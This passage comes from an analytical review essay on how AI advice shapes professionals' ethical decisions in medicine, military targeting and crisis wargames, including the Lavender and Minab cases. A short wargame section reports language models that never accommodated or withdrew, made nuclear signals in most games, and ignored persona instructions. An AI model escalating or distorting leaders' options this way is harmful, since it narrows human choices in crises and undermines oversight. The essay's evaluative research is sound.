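| Other patients, to April 2020 | 0.9% | 3.0% |

The prompts roughly quadrupled the rate among high-risk patients, and most of the increase lasted. Here AI led people towards a hard ethical task, whereas according to theories of moral buffering, it should help them avoid one. The software gave only factual advice about risk and left the doctor and patient to decide what to do about it.

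The list still involved a value judgement. By the benchmark used for strikes, a 10 per cent threshold implies that missing a conversation with a dying patient is nine times as bad as having an unnecessary one. That seems defensible, since an unnecessary conversation about a patient's wishes does far less harm than a mistaken strike. About 35 per cent of the high-risk patients had died by the end of the study, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

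Conversations also became more common with patients who had not been rated high-risk. A list can make people neglect anyone who isn't on it, which would have been a serious problem here because these patients accounted for 44 per cent of the deaths. Manz and colleagues suggest this happened because clinicians got used to thinking about mortality. The weekly emails, which counted conversations with all patients, could also have caused the increase.

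The trial can't separate the effect of the predictions from the effects of the reminders and the comparisons with colleagues. Clinicians had already received individual performance emails for about a year, so feedback alone had not been enough. But reminders about patients chosen in some simpler way might have worked nearly as well. Even with the prompts, clinicians recorded no conversation for about 85 per cent of visits by high-risk patients.

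In the later study, the share of patients who died having received chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their last 14 days also fell, from 10.4 per cent of deaths (24 of 231) to 7.5 per cent (72 of 957). A difference that size could easily be chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for clinic and time period, which changed the estimated reduction in the odds from 30 per cent to 75 per cent. Among high-risk patients, at whom the reminders were aimed, the adjusted result just missed significance. Hospice enrolment, intensive care and deaths in hospital did not detectably change.

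Treatment in the last two weeks of life often does more harm than good, but some patients want it anyway. In their trial, Manz and colleagues found that more doctors raised the subject, but did not measure patients' quality of life or distress, so it is unclear whether patients were better off.

### Wrong advice and the limits of explanations

Ethical decisions in medicine depend on getting the facts right. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong AI advice affects diagnosis. They gave hospital clinicians in 13 American states short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, the survey ran from April 2022 to January 2023, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to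 see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard AI and explanations, but fell by 11.3 points with an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations did not restore accuracy, although they should have revealed the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

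These professionals relied too much on the AI, even on a task they know well. This also raises a fairness question, because a biased system can perform well on average while concentrating its errors on one group, such as the very old. However, the clinicians were answering a survey and could not examine the patient or order another test. The judge in Wisconsin and the hotline workers in Allegheny had other sources to check, which probably made them harder to mislead.

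Newer work gives little reason to expect more from explanations of this kind. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a May 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when the AI also highlighted the areas behind its prediction. The 0.8-point gain from highlighting could have been due to chance. In the 2025 triage pilot by Smith and colleagues, explanations most affected people who already agreed with the AI. The researchers conclude that explanations reinforce trust rather than create it.

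An explanation that mainly reassures people who already agree with the AI is a weak safeguard, because they are the least likely to notice a mistake they share with it. To protect patients, explanations would have to make clinicians reject wrong advice more often than right advice. In Jabbour's experiment, they did not do this to any useful extent.

### The price of overruling the machine

A doctor may doubt an AI's advice and follow it anyway. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence at Brunel University, raises this worry in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). An expert who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing may seem less risky. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement of how doctors behave. Following the AI could protect doctors from blame much as official recommendations may have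 protected Kentucky's judges.

Doctors who follow wrong AI advice because they fear liability would leave the same records as doctors who follow it because of automation bias. Better training might help a doctor who believes the advice, but one who knows it is wrong and is afraid to say so needs the hospital's backing instead. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking doctors for a private judgement before they enter the official one.

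Such a doctor might also suffer moral distress, the distress of feeling unable to do what one believes is right. This is likely in triage, where a medic who defers to the AI may watch the other patient die. Disagreeing was easier with the Pennsylvania system, because a clinician who thought a conversation was inappropriate could ignore the reminder or tick a box to stop it. Neither that trial nor the published In the Moment results report how clinicians felt about going against the AI, so we can't tell from them how much of the clinicians' agreement was reluctant.

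### Skill after months with AI

The best-known evidence that AI might weaken clinicians' abilities comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. Spotting growths on a screen is a technical skill, so this evidence bears on moral deskilling only by analogy.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. After that, the AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of six points with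 a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, but the study's design allows other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the four centres filled the free time with patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic procedures, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the UK's Science Media Centre that this increase could have lowered detection by making doctors tired or hasty. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

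There are further reasons for caution. Detection fell by 15 points among the five women and by 3 points among the 14 men. The drop among the men could easily be due to chance, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference between the two groups. Detection fell most at the centres where it had started highest, as would be expected if their early figures were partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. However, the overall fall in detection remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

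In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors were reallocating their skill. When a tool reliably finds growths, doctors may focus less on searching and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. That does no harm until the tool fails or is unavailable. In a reply printed alongside the letter, the Polish researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and asked for proper trials.

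*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

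| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group got detectably worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy, since some of them did very few in the last phase. A small loss remains possible, and the practice the inexperienced doctors gained during those years could have hidden one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial, describes as reassuring a further study of more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years, which found no decline in unassisted work. Its authors included developers of the AI system.

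The Polish and Norwegian results may differ because the doctors worked differently. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have searched less carefully on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether and knew that nothing would catch what they missed. If so, the Polish study recorded a lapse of attention that doctors could reverse, and the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak.

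Finding growths is only loosely analogous to making ethical judgements. A growth is either there or not, and a laboratory can confirm what it is within days, but a doctor who decides not to tell a patient that they are dying may never learn whether that was right. Ethical skill could decay more easily because mistakes go uncorrected, or less easily because doctors also practise it outside work.

The Pennsylvania clinics would be a good place for a more direct test. Their software took over part of an ethical task, identifying patients who might need to talk about dying, and Manz and colleagues kept the prompts running throughout the follow-up. If a hospital switched off the prompts after some years and conversations with high-risk patients fell below the original 3.4 per cent, that would be evidence that doctors had stopped noticing these patients themselves. If the rate stayed well above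 3.4 per cent, doctors would have learned the habit from the prompts.

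## Surveys, interviews and wargames with professionals

To study decisions such as whether to start a war, researchers ask officers and officials what they think, or watch what they do in simulated crises, known as wargames. Nobody can run a trial of such decisions like the one of the reminders in Pennsylvania's clinics.

### What senior officers say they would trust

A conjoint survey measures how much weight officers give to precision, human control, the law and civilian lives when these conflict. Respondents rate a series of invented profiles whose features vary at random, and the researcher estimates from the ratings how much each feature matters to them. Asking about each consideration separately would reveal less, because officers would probably say that all of them matter.

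In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used this design in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where the military trains its future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to Lushenko's earlier article for the Modern War Institute, *Trust but Verify*. They imagined the US Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated nine versions of that technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

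One profile might describe a ground-based system for strikes, with maximum precision and full autonomy, that kills about 20 civilians, saves about 200 soldiers and contributes a great deal to the mission. International rules govern it, and France has it too. The next profile might differ in six of these nine features. Because the features vary independently, profiles with full autonomy and profiles with shared human control have, on average, the same mix of other features. Any difference in average trust must come from autonomy or chance. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.59 for full autonomy and 0.68 for shared control, a difference of 0.09, or about a third of a point on the original scale.

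| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | highest number instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Control | full autonomy instead of shared | −0.09 |
| Regulation | international instead of none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | gathering intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | high instead of medium | +0.05 |

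Officers' trust did not detectably depend on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had it. They trusted a fully autonomous system even less when its purpose was to strike. But they also trusted manually operated systems less than systems with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. Average trust was almost the same under international rules (0.67) as under American ones (0.66), so officers may simply have wanted some regulation, although Lushenko stresses the effect of international regulation.

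Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, but effect sizes in a conjoint survey depend on the range of values the researcher chooses for each attribute. One officer's comment mentions profiles with 1,000 to 2,000 civilian deaths, and going from almost none to that many is a much bigger change than going from moderate to maximum precision.

The ratings also may not measure what Lushenko means by trust, which is the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected. A weapon that kills hundreds of civilians every time it is used is still reliable in that sense, and the officers who rated it lower probably disapproved of it. The survey is therefore better evidence about their values than about how far they would rely on an AI. The officers were also rating equipment used by an army in the field, not an adviser to a president, although Lushenko presents the results as evidence about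 AI in strategic decisions.

Their written comments show some of the reasoning. One officer would accept civilian deaths from a system "if it saves at least as many US soldiers". This is outcome-based reasoning that gives a civilian and a soldier equal weight, which differs from the legal test of proportionality. Another officer wanted precision above 95 per cent from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable". On the benchmark for strikes, requiring 95 per cent certainty means treating a wrongful strike as 19 times as bad as the harm a correct one prevents. The same person could hold both views, because accepting civilian deaths beside a lawful target is different from accepting a high chance of hitting the wrong target.

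### Supporting a weapon without trusting it

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, describes a separate survey at the same colleges in the same month. Each officer read about an AI used for either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and rated their trust in it and support for it. A comparison group read a description that left these features out. Compared with that group, trust in strategic AI was 18.8 per cent lower under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower under human oversight.

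The gap between support and trust was widest for battlefield AI under machine oversight, which officers supported significantly more than they trusted. Lushenko suggests that they feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare they would not choose. They may also have decided that using a fast system with known faults is better than being slower than the enemy. In either case, commanders could give an operator a system they had approved without trusting it, and the operator would then have to judge when to overrule it.

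In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 university students training as officers in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. The Modern War Institute article reports that they trusted the AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The difference could come from age, familiarity with AI or never having commanded anyone in combat, and a survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

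### A platoon leader's mistake

Survey respondents answer questions about hypothetical weapons. People who have approved real attacks could say more about how they weighed the risk to others, what they did when they doubted what was on a screen, and how they have coped with the result. Such accounts are harder to get, partly because so much of the work is secret.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case that did not involve AI. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers looking through high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos told his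 commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

The agreement between his sources made the decision look safer than it was. Suppose each of three sources is right 80 per cent of the time, and an enemy is as likely to be there as not. If the sources err independently and all three report an enemy, the probability that one is there is more than 98 per cent. But if the snipers and gunners saw what the intercepts had led them to expect, the three reports may be little better evidence than one, which would leave the probability near 80 per cent. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. It could have done so only if it had evidence the soldiers lacked or was less affected by their expectations.

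He nevertheless argues that a machine should inform such decisions and never make them. In close combat, a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos believes that telling these apart takes a human understanding of intent that computation can't supply. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less for them to misidentify. This is one man's argument, and his own story supports only part of it. The story shows that an experienced commander with good information can be badly wrong, which is a reason to want help. It doesn't show that a machine would have judged worse.

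Ramos's account is also relevant to moral buffering. He could have blamed several people and instruments, but he blamed none of them. A soldier given a recommendation by an AI might do the same, or might find it easier to blame the system.

The long-term risk for such people is moral injury, lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something they believe is deeply wrong. Theories conflict on whether AI assistance lowers or raises this risk. Operators should suffer less if the machine eases their guilt. But they may suffer more if they follow its recommendation against their own judgement because the institution expects it, since they will remember having known better. The experiments on felt responsibility can't settle this, because the Belgian cadets rated their responsibility moments after an imaginary strike, whereas Ramos was writing 17 years after a real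 one.

### How experts react to AI in a crisis

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two survey experiments with American national security experts, who read about a crisis between states and said how they would respond. The experts were less likely to take military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. They also thought retaliation for an accident that killed American troops was more deserved if the accident involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators.

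These experts were therefore more cautious when their own side used AI and more aggressive when the other side did. Their caution was justified only if the AI's analysis was less reliable than a human's. Otherwise, they relied on it too little. Their harsher response to accidents with autonomous weapons is harder to justify, because such accidents seem, if anything, less likely to be deliberate. An expert might reply that a state that fields an unpredictable weapon deserves more blame for what the weapon does.

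Later studies give conflicting evidence on whether professionals discount advice because it comes from a machine. The Israeli personnel who used a replica of a targeting system were strongly averse to its recommendations. But when Kahn and colleagues had West Point cadets identify aircraft in 2025, the cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI (6.5 per cent of rounds) as after advice from a human analyst (6.1 per cent). The cadets could check a picture themselves, while the Israeli personnel had to trust the intelligence they were given.

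### A game about Taiwan

*When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that wargames are more realistic than surveys because players face the consequences of their choices within the game. It also argues that much of a wargame's value lies in how players reach a decision, especially when the game is run only once or twice.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame enough times to compare groups. Their 214 players, who had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, formed 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

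The teams first set the rules for a new AI weapon. They could let it fire automatically, use it only to pick targets or not use it at all. They also decided when the ships' crews could open fire. The researchers assigned each team at random to hear that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew was well or poorly trained. In the second half, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The teams then chose how to respond to China, which in some versions wanted to escalate and in others wanted to keep things as they were.

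China's attitude affected what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. This seems to conflict with the officers' survey, in which precision raised trust more than any feature except a low number of civilian deaths. Perhaps accuracy matters less to people facing a swarm of boats with orders to put American lives first. But with so few teams, an effect could easily have gone undetected. If half the teams had the accurate weapon, the comparison is between two groups of 24, and the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points for an action that about half the teams choose.

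Of the teams that acted aggressively in the first half, 94 per cent did so again in the second. Of those that had tried to calm things down, 65 per cent turned aggressive in the second half, after an accident for which their own side was to blame.

The players received no advice from an AI. The researchers also had three OpenAI models simulate teams playing the same game, and the two stronger models were more likely than the human players to let the AI weapon pick targets. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed with one another, and it made no significant difference whether the instructions described them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Much better models have since replaced all three, so these findings may no longer hold. They still suggest that, before using a current model to rehearse a crisis, a staff should test whether it can simulate a colleague who objects.

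### Advisers and adversaries

Several other games also give the AI to the enemy. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes randomised crisis games run in early 2023 for players with at least ten years' experience. The games varied how much the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a game in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI that played Russia over five turns, which represented about 24 hours of an Arctic crisis. The game tested whether the AI behaved as Russia plausibly would. Such games can prepare officials for an opponent that uses AI, but they don't show how officials use AI advice themselves.

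In a workshop described by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the organisers offered experts a hypothetical AI assistant during a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The assistant could suggest military options and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about it. The think tank concludes that AI could slow decisions in a crisis, because leaders would spend time weighing and authenticating its output. Such scrutiny is the opposite of automation bias, and is what one would hope for from people deciding whether to go to war. But delay had no real consequences in the simulation, and the same experts might ask fewer questions during an actual missile attack.

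Recent nuclear wargames have often had no human players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever accommodated the opponent or withdrew, even under acute pressure. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the 21 games, though full-scale nuclear war was rare.

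Newer models have replaced these too, and a model that plays a leader may behave differently from one that advises a leader. Still, an AI adviser that never proposed backing down would restrict a president's options, much as a badly designed screen restricts a gunner's, and the president might not notice the omission. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for experimental games that show how AI influences people making hard decisions. The most useful experiment would give an AI adviser to a randomly chosen half of the teams, have it recommend escalation in some games and restraint in others, and record which arguments the players repeated to one another.

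### What scholars expect

Scholars began predicting how AI would change ethical decisions long before most of these studies. Poszler and Lange reviewed work published by the end of 2023 and found that scholars hoped AI would help individuals but feared it would harm society. Their searches returned 1,211 results, of which 34 were relevant, and they found another 11 publications by following citations.

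The central claim is that a system does more good by guiding people's own deliberation than by supplying an answer. For example, it might ask a commander who else is in the building and whether a smaller weapon would be enough, instead of recommending the strike.

Much of this literature is argument. Poszler and Lange started their search from key papers that were conceptual, several of them about artificial moral advisers that hardly anyone had used, and their own framework is a set of proposals. Later results fit parts of the framework. In the Belgian pilot study, cadets felt least responsible when the AI recommended an action outright. In the Colorado trial, a score that left the decision open seems to have let social workers concentrate on what had changed in a family. Neither study tested the framework's central claim, because neither compared a system that asks questions with one that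 gives answers.

### What people say and what they do

Surveys of trust in AI seem to be a poor way to find operators who follow its advice too readily. The best evidence comes from the aircraft task. Kahn and colleagues asked the cadets and the comparable members of the public how far they agreed with seven statements about AI. On the resulting scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' trust averaged 0.61 and the public's 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often.

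Some specific beliefs did match behaviour. More of the public agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 26.6 percentage points, while more of the cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points. The cadets were also more likely to worry about AI's dangers, though they were keener on its benefits. But when the researchers compared individuals, allowing for training, experience with AI and other differences, they found no detectable link between people's beliefs about AI and whether they followed its mistakes. That analysis covered 870 rounds and could have missed a modest link.

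A 2023 study from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI explained its recommendations more fully. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. The Australian cadets often said that the labels on their screens had influenced them, although the labels had no detectable effect on their decisions.

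Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, warn that people may claim to trust a technology to look good and then act differently. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording choices. At RWTH Aachen University in Germany, they had 43 people decide whether to do a driving task manually or leave it to an automated agent. The settings were a city, a hospital and a warehouse. Both the setting and the degree of risk significantly affected who kept control. The agent's reliability seemed to matter a great deal, while the type of decision support made no apparent difference. The participants were not professionals and nobody could get hurt, so the study is weak evidence about soldiers or doctors. But if the same person keeps control in one place and gives it up in another, researchers can't predict both choices from a single question about trust.

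A wary operator may also have good reason to defer to an AI. A gunner who thinks the AI is right only 65 per cent of the time should still believe it in fog, if their own eyesight is right 55 per cent of the time in those conditions. A second gunner, who thinks it is right 90 per cent of the time, should overrule it in daylight if their own eyesight is then right 95 per cent of the time. The first gunner would seem more sceptical on a questionnaire, despite being the one who defers. An army could learn more about which operators rely too much on AI by giving them some wrong labels in training and counting how many they catch.

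## Case reports from nuclear warning, air defence and AI-assisted strikes

Surveys and wargames can only imitate a decision to kill. When a real one goes badly wrong, investigators and journalists sometimes piece together how it happened. Some of the best-known cases predate modern AI and involve computers that tracked missiles and aircraft by fixed rules, but the crews had much the same problem as the gunner at the checkpoint.

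### Missile alarms and unidentified aircraft

| Case | What the machine showed | What else the operators had to go on | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning bunker, September 1983 | one American missile launch, then four more | a new satellite system; no sign of missiles on ground radar | a few minutes |
| USS Vincennes, July 1988 | an aircraft climbing from an Iranian airport and sending a civilian code | a gun battle with Iranian boats; reports of fighters at the same airport | under 4 minutes |
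| American Patriot crew, March 2003 | a missile diving at their battery | no friendly signal from the aircraft | about 1 minute |

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the Soviet bunker, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He explained years later that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. He also said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently fooled the satellites.

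By the benchmark for strikes, a 50% chance that the alarm was real was far too low to justify retaliation. Retaliating could not have stopped missiles already in flight, so acting on a true alarm would have saved few lives, while acting on a false one could have killed many millions. But the account comes mostly from Petrov's own memories, which he shared in interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed. His being right is also weak evidence that he judged well. Since no attack ever came, an officer who dismissed every Cold War alarm would also have been right each time.

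The American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain believed a fighter was descending towards his ship and ignoring radio warnings. The record of this case is unusually good because the navy's investigators could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. The tapes showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, but the crew had reported a descent and a military code. An operator had probably picked up the military code from another aircraft still at the airport. The investigators thought the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

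*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) instead treats automation bias as a primary cause. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system labelled the airliner with a fighter's icon, and the crew believed the icon despite contrary data. If the icon came from a crew member's mistaken entry, both accounts could be partly right, because the rest of the crew would have mistaken a colleague's guess for the system's output. The captain of a nearby American frigate tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat, so a better decision was possible, though his ship was not in the gun battle.

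The Patriot system's software classified a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired, believing they were acting in self-defence, and killed both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed an American navy pilot whose jet the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. Official inquiries examined these deaths, but the public accounts are much less detailed than the navy's report on the Vincennes.

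The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software and that the procedures were largely automatic. Those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the board counted nine Iraqi missile attacks and 41,000 coalition aircraft flights. If the software had detected all nine attacks but mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, 41 of its 50 alarms would have been false. An alarm can therefore be a poor reason to fire even when the software identifies almost every flight correctly.

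### Lavender and the limits on civilian deaths

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine. They described Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. According to the officers, it marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and a check of several hundred cases had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, up to about 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake.

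One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male, and said they had "zero added-value as a human". This check could show that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked the wrong man. The officer handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets would take 20 minutes, so a lack of working hours doesn't fully explain the haste. The officers also described pressure from superiors for more targets, and said the army did not require them to find out why the system had chosen someone.

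The officers' commanders decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. The officers said that in the first weeks the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior militant commander. The army often bombed men at home, where their families were. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike.

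Such a limit is a value judgement about how many civilian deaths are acceptable to kill one militant. It also affects the ratio of civilian to militant deaths far more than the software's accuracy does. If a strike kills the 15 civilians its limit allows, and the system identifies militants correctly 90 per cent of the time, an average of 0.9 militants and 15.1 civilians die, or about 17 civilians for each militant. A perfect system would reduce that only to 15, whereas lowering the limit to five would reduce it to about six with no improvement in accuracy. An officer who spent an hour on each name instead of 20 seconds could have prevented some mistaken identities, but the limit would still have permitted most of the deaths.

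The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against its military advantage. A commander could similarly defend a numerical limit on expected civilian harm as a ceiling that never made a strike lawful by itself.

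The two accounts may differ partly because the military described the rules and the officers described what they did. But they also directly contradict each other about what Lavender was for. The officers' account comes from six anonymous people who chose to speak, and the military has not released logs that would show how long reviews took or how often officers rejected a name.

The Guardian, which published the same testimony, quoted an officer who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is close to a first-hand description of moral buffering. The officer also trusted a statistical system more than a grieving soldier. This is a reason to use the system, since a soldier who wants revenge may be worse at telling militants from civilians. But that advantage does not help if commanders have raised the number of civilians a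 strike is allowed to kill.

### A school on a target list

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, two American cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab, according to a United Nations fact-finding mission whose findings EconoTimes summarises in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

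The mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, also gives at least 157. The Associated Press reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that Airwars identified that many victims by name and puts the toll between 157 and 168. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave 156, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media gave 168 dead according to the Associated Press, but 168 children and 14 adults according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. Crootof gave at least 175 in April. The best-supported minimum is 157 because that count is based on named victims.

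The school stood inside the walls of a Revolutionary Guard base. The building was once part of the base, but Iran fenced it off and converted it more than ten years before the strike, according to the Associated Press. In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool. That tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

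According to the New York Times, the military used seven-year-old imagery. The imagery's age can't fully explain the mistake, since the building had already been a school for years by 2019 and the analyst spotted the change at about that time. Identifying the school required comparing the picture with an older one or finding another kind of information. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

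The military had further chances to catch the error. Reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it. In the later steps, according to Defense One (2026), a specialist matches each target with a weapon, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the list into orders. Each of these people could easily assume that someone earlier had established what the building was.

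Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

If that is right, ignorance is a weak excuse for the commanders, as it is for the gunner who skipped the briefing on the labels. The commanders might answer that delaying every strike that relied on an old record would have left Iranian missiles able to hit American forces. But that argument is much stronger for a missile launcher about to fire than for a building that had been on a list for years.

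### People, software or both

Early reports blamed people. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), officials told the New York Times on 11 March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it "human error in wartime". The same day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that the cause was probably an intelligence error in the target list. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who build such lists and said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets rather than fixed ones like this base. Albergotti argues that an AI that searched public information might have prevented the strike.

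Bloomberg gave a different account in September, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. According to EconoTimes' summary, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site. The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir, then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars now took minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

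Both accounts can be true if people left a false entry in the database, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and other people approved it. The recommendation would then have added no evidence that the building was military. Suppose that 95 per cent of entries in a target database are correct. If software copies an entry, the chance of error stays at 5 per cent. If a separate system that is right 90 per cent of the time checks the entry and agrees, the chance of error falls to about 0.6 per cent. An operator who mistakes a copy for a check will expect about six wrong targets in a list of 1,000 when there are actually 50.

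The commanders in Cohen's report ignored warnings that were also in the databases. Someone who simply trusted computers would have heeded them, so overreliance on AI doesn't explain everything. A wish to strike quickly explains both why commanders ignored the warnings and why staff accepted Maven's list. However, the people who trusted Maven may not have been the ones who ignored the warnings.

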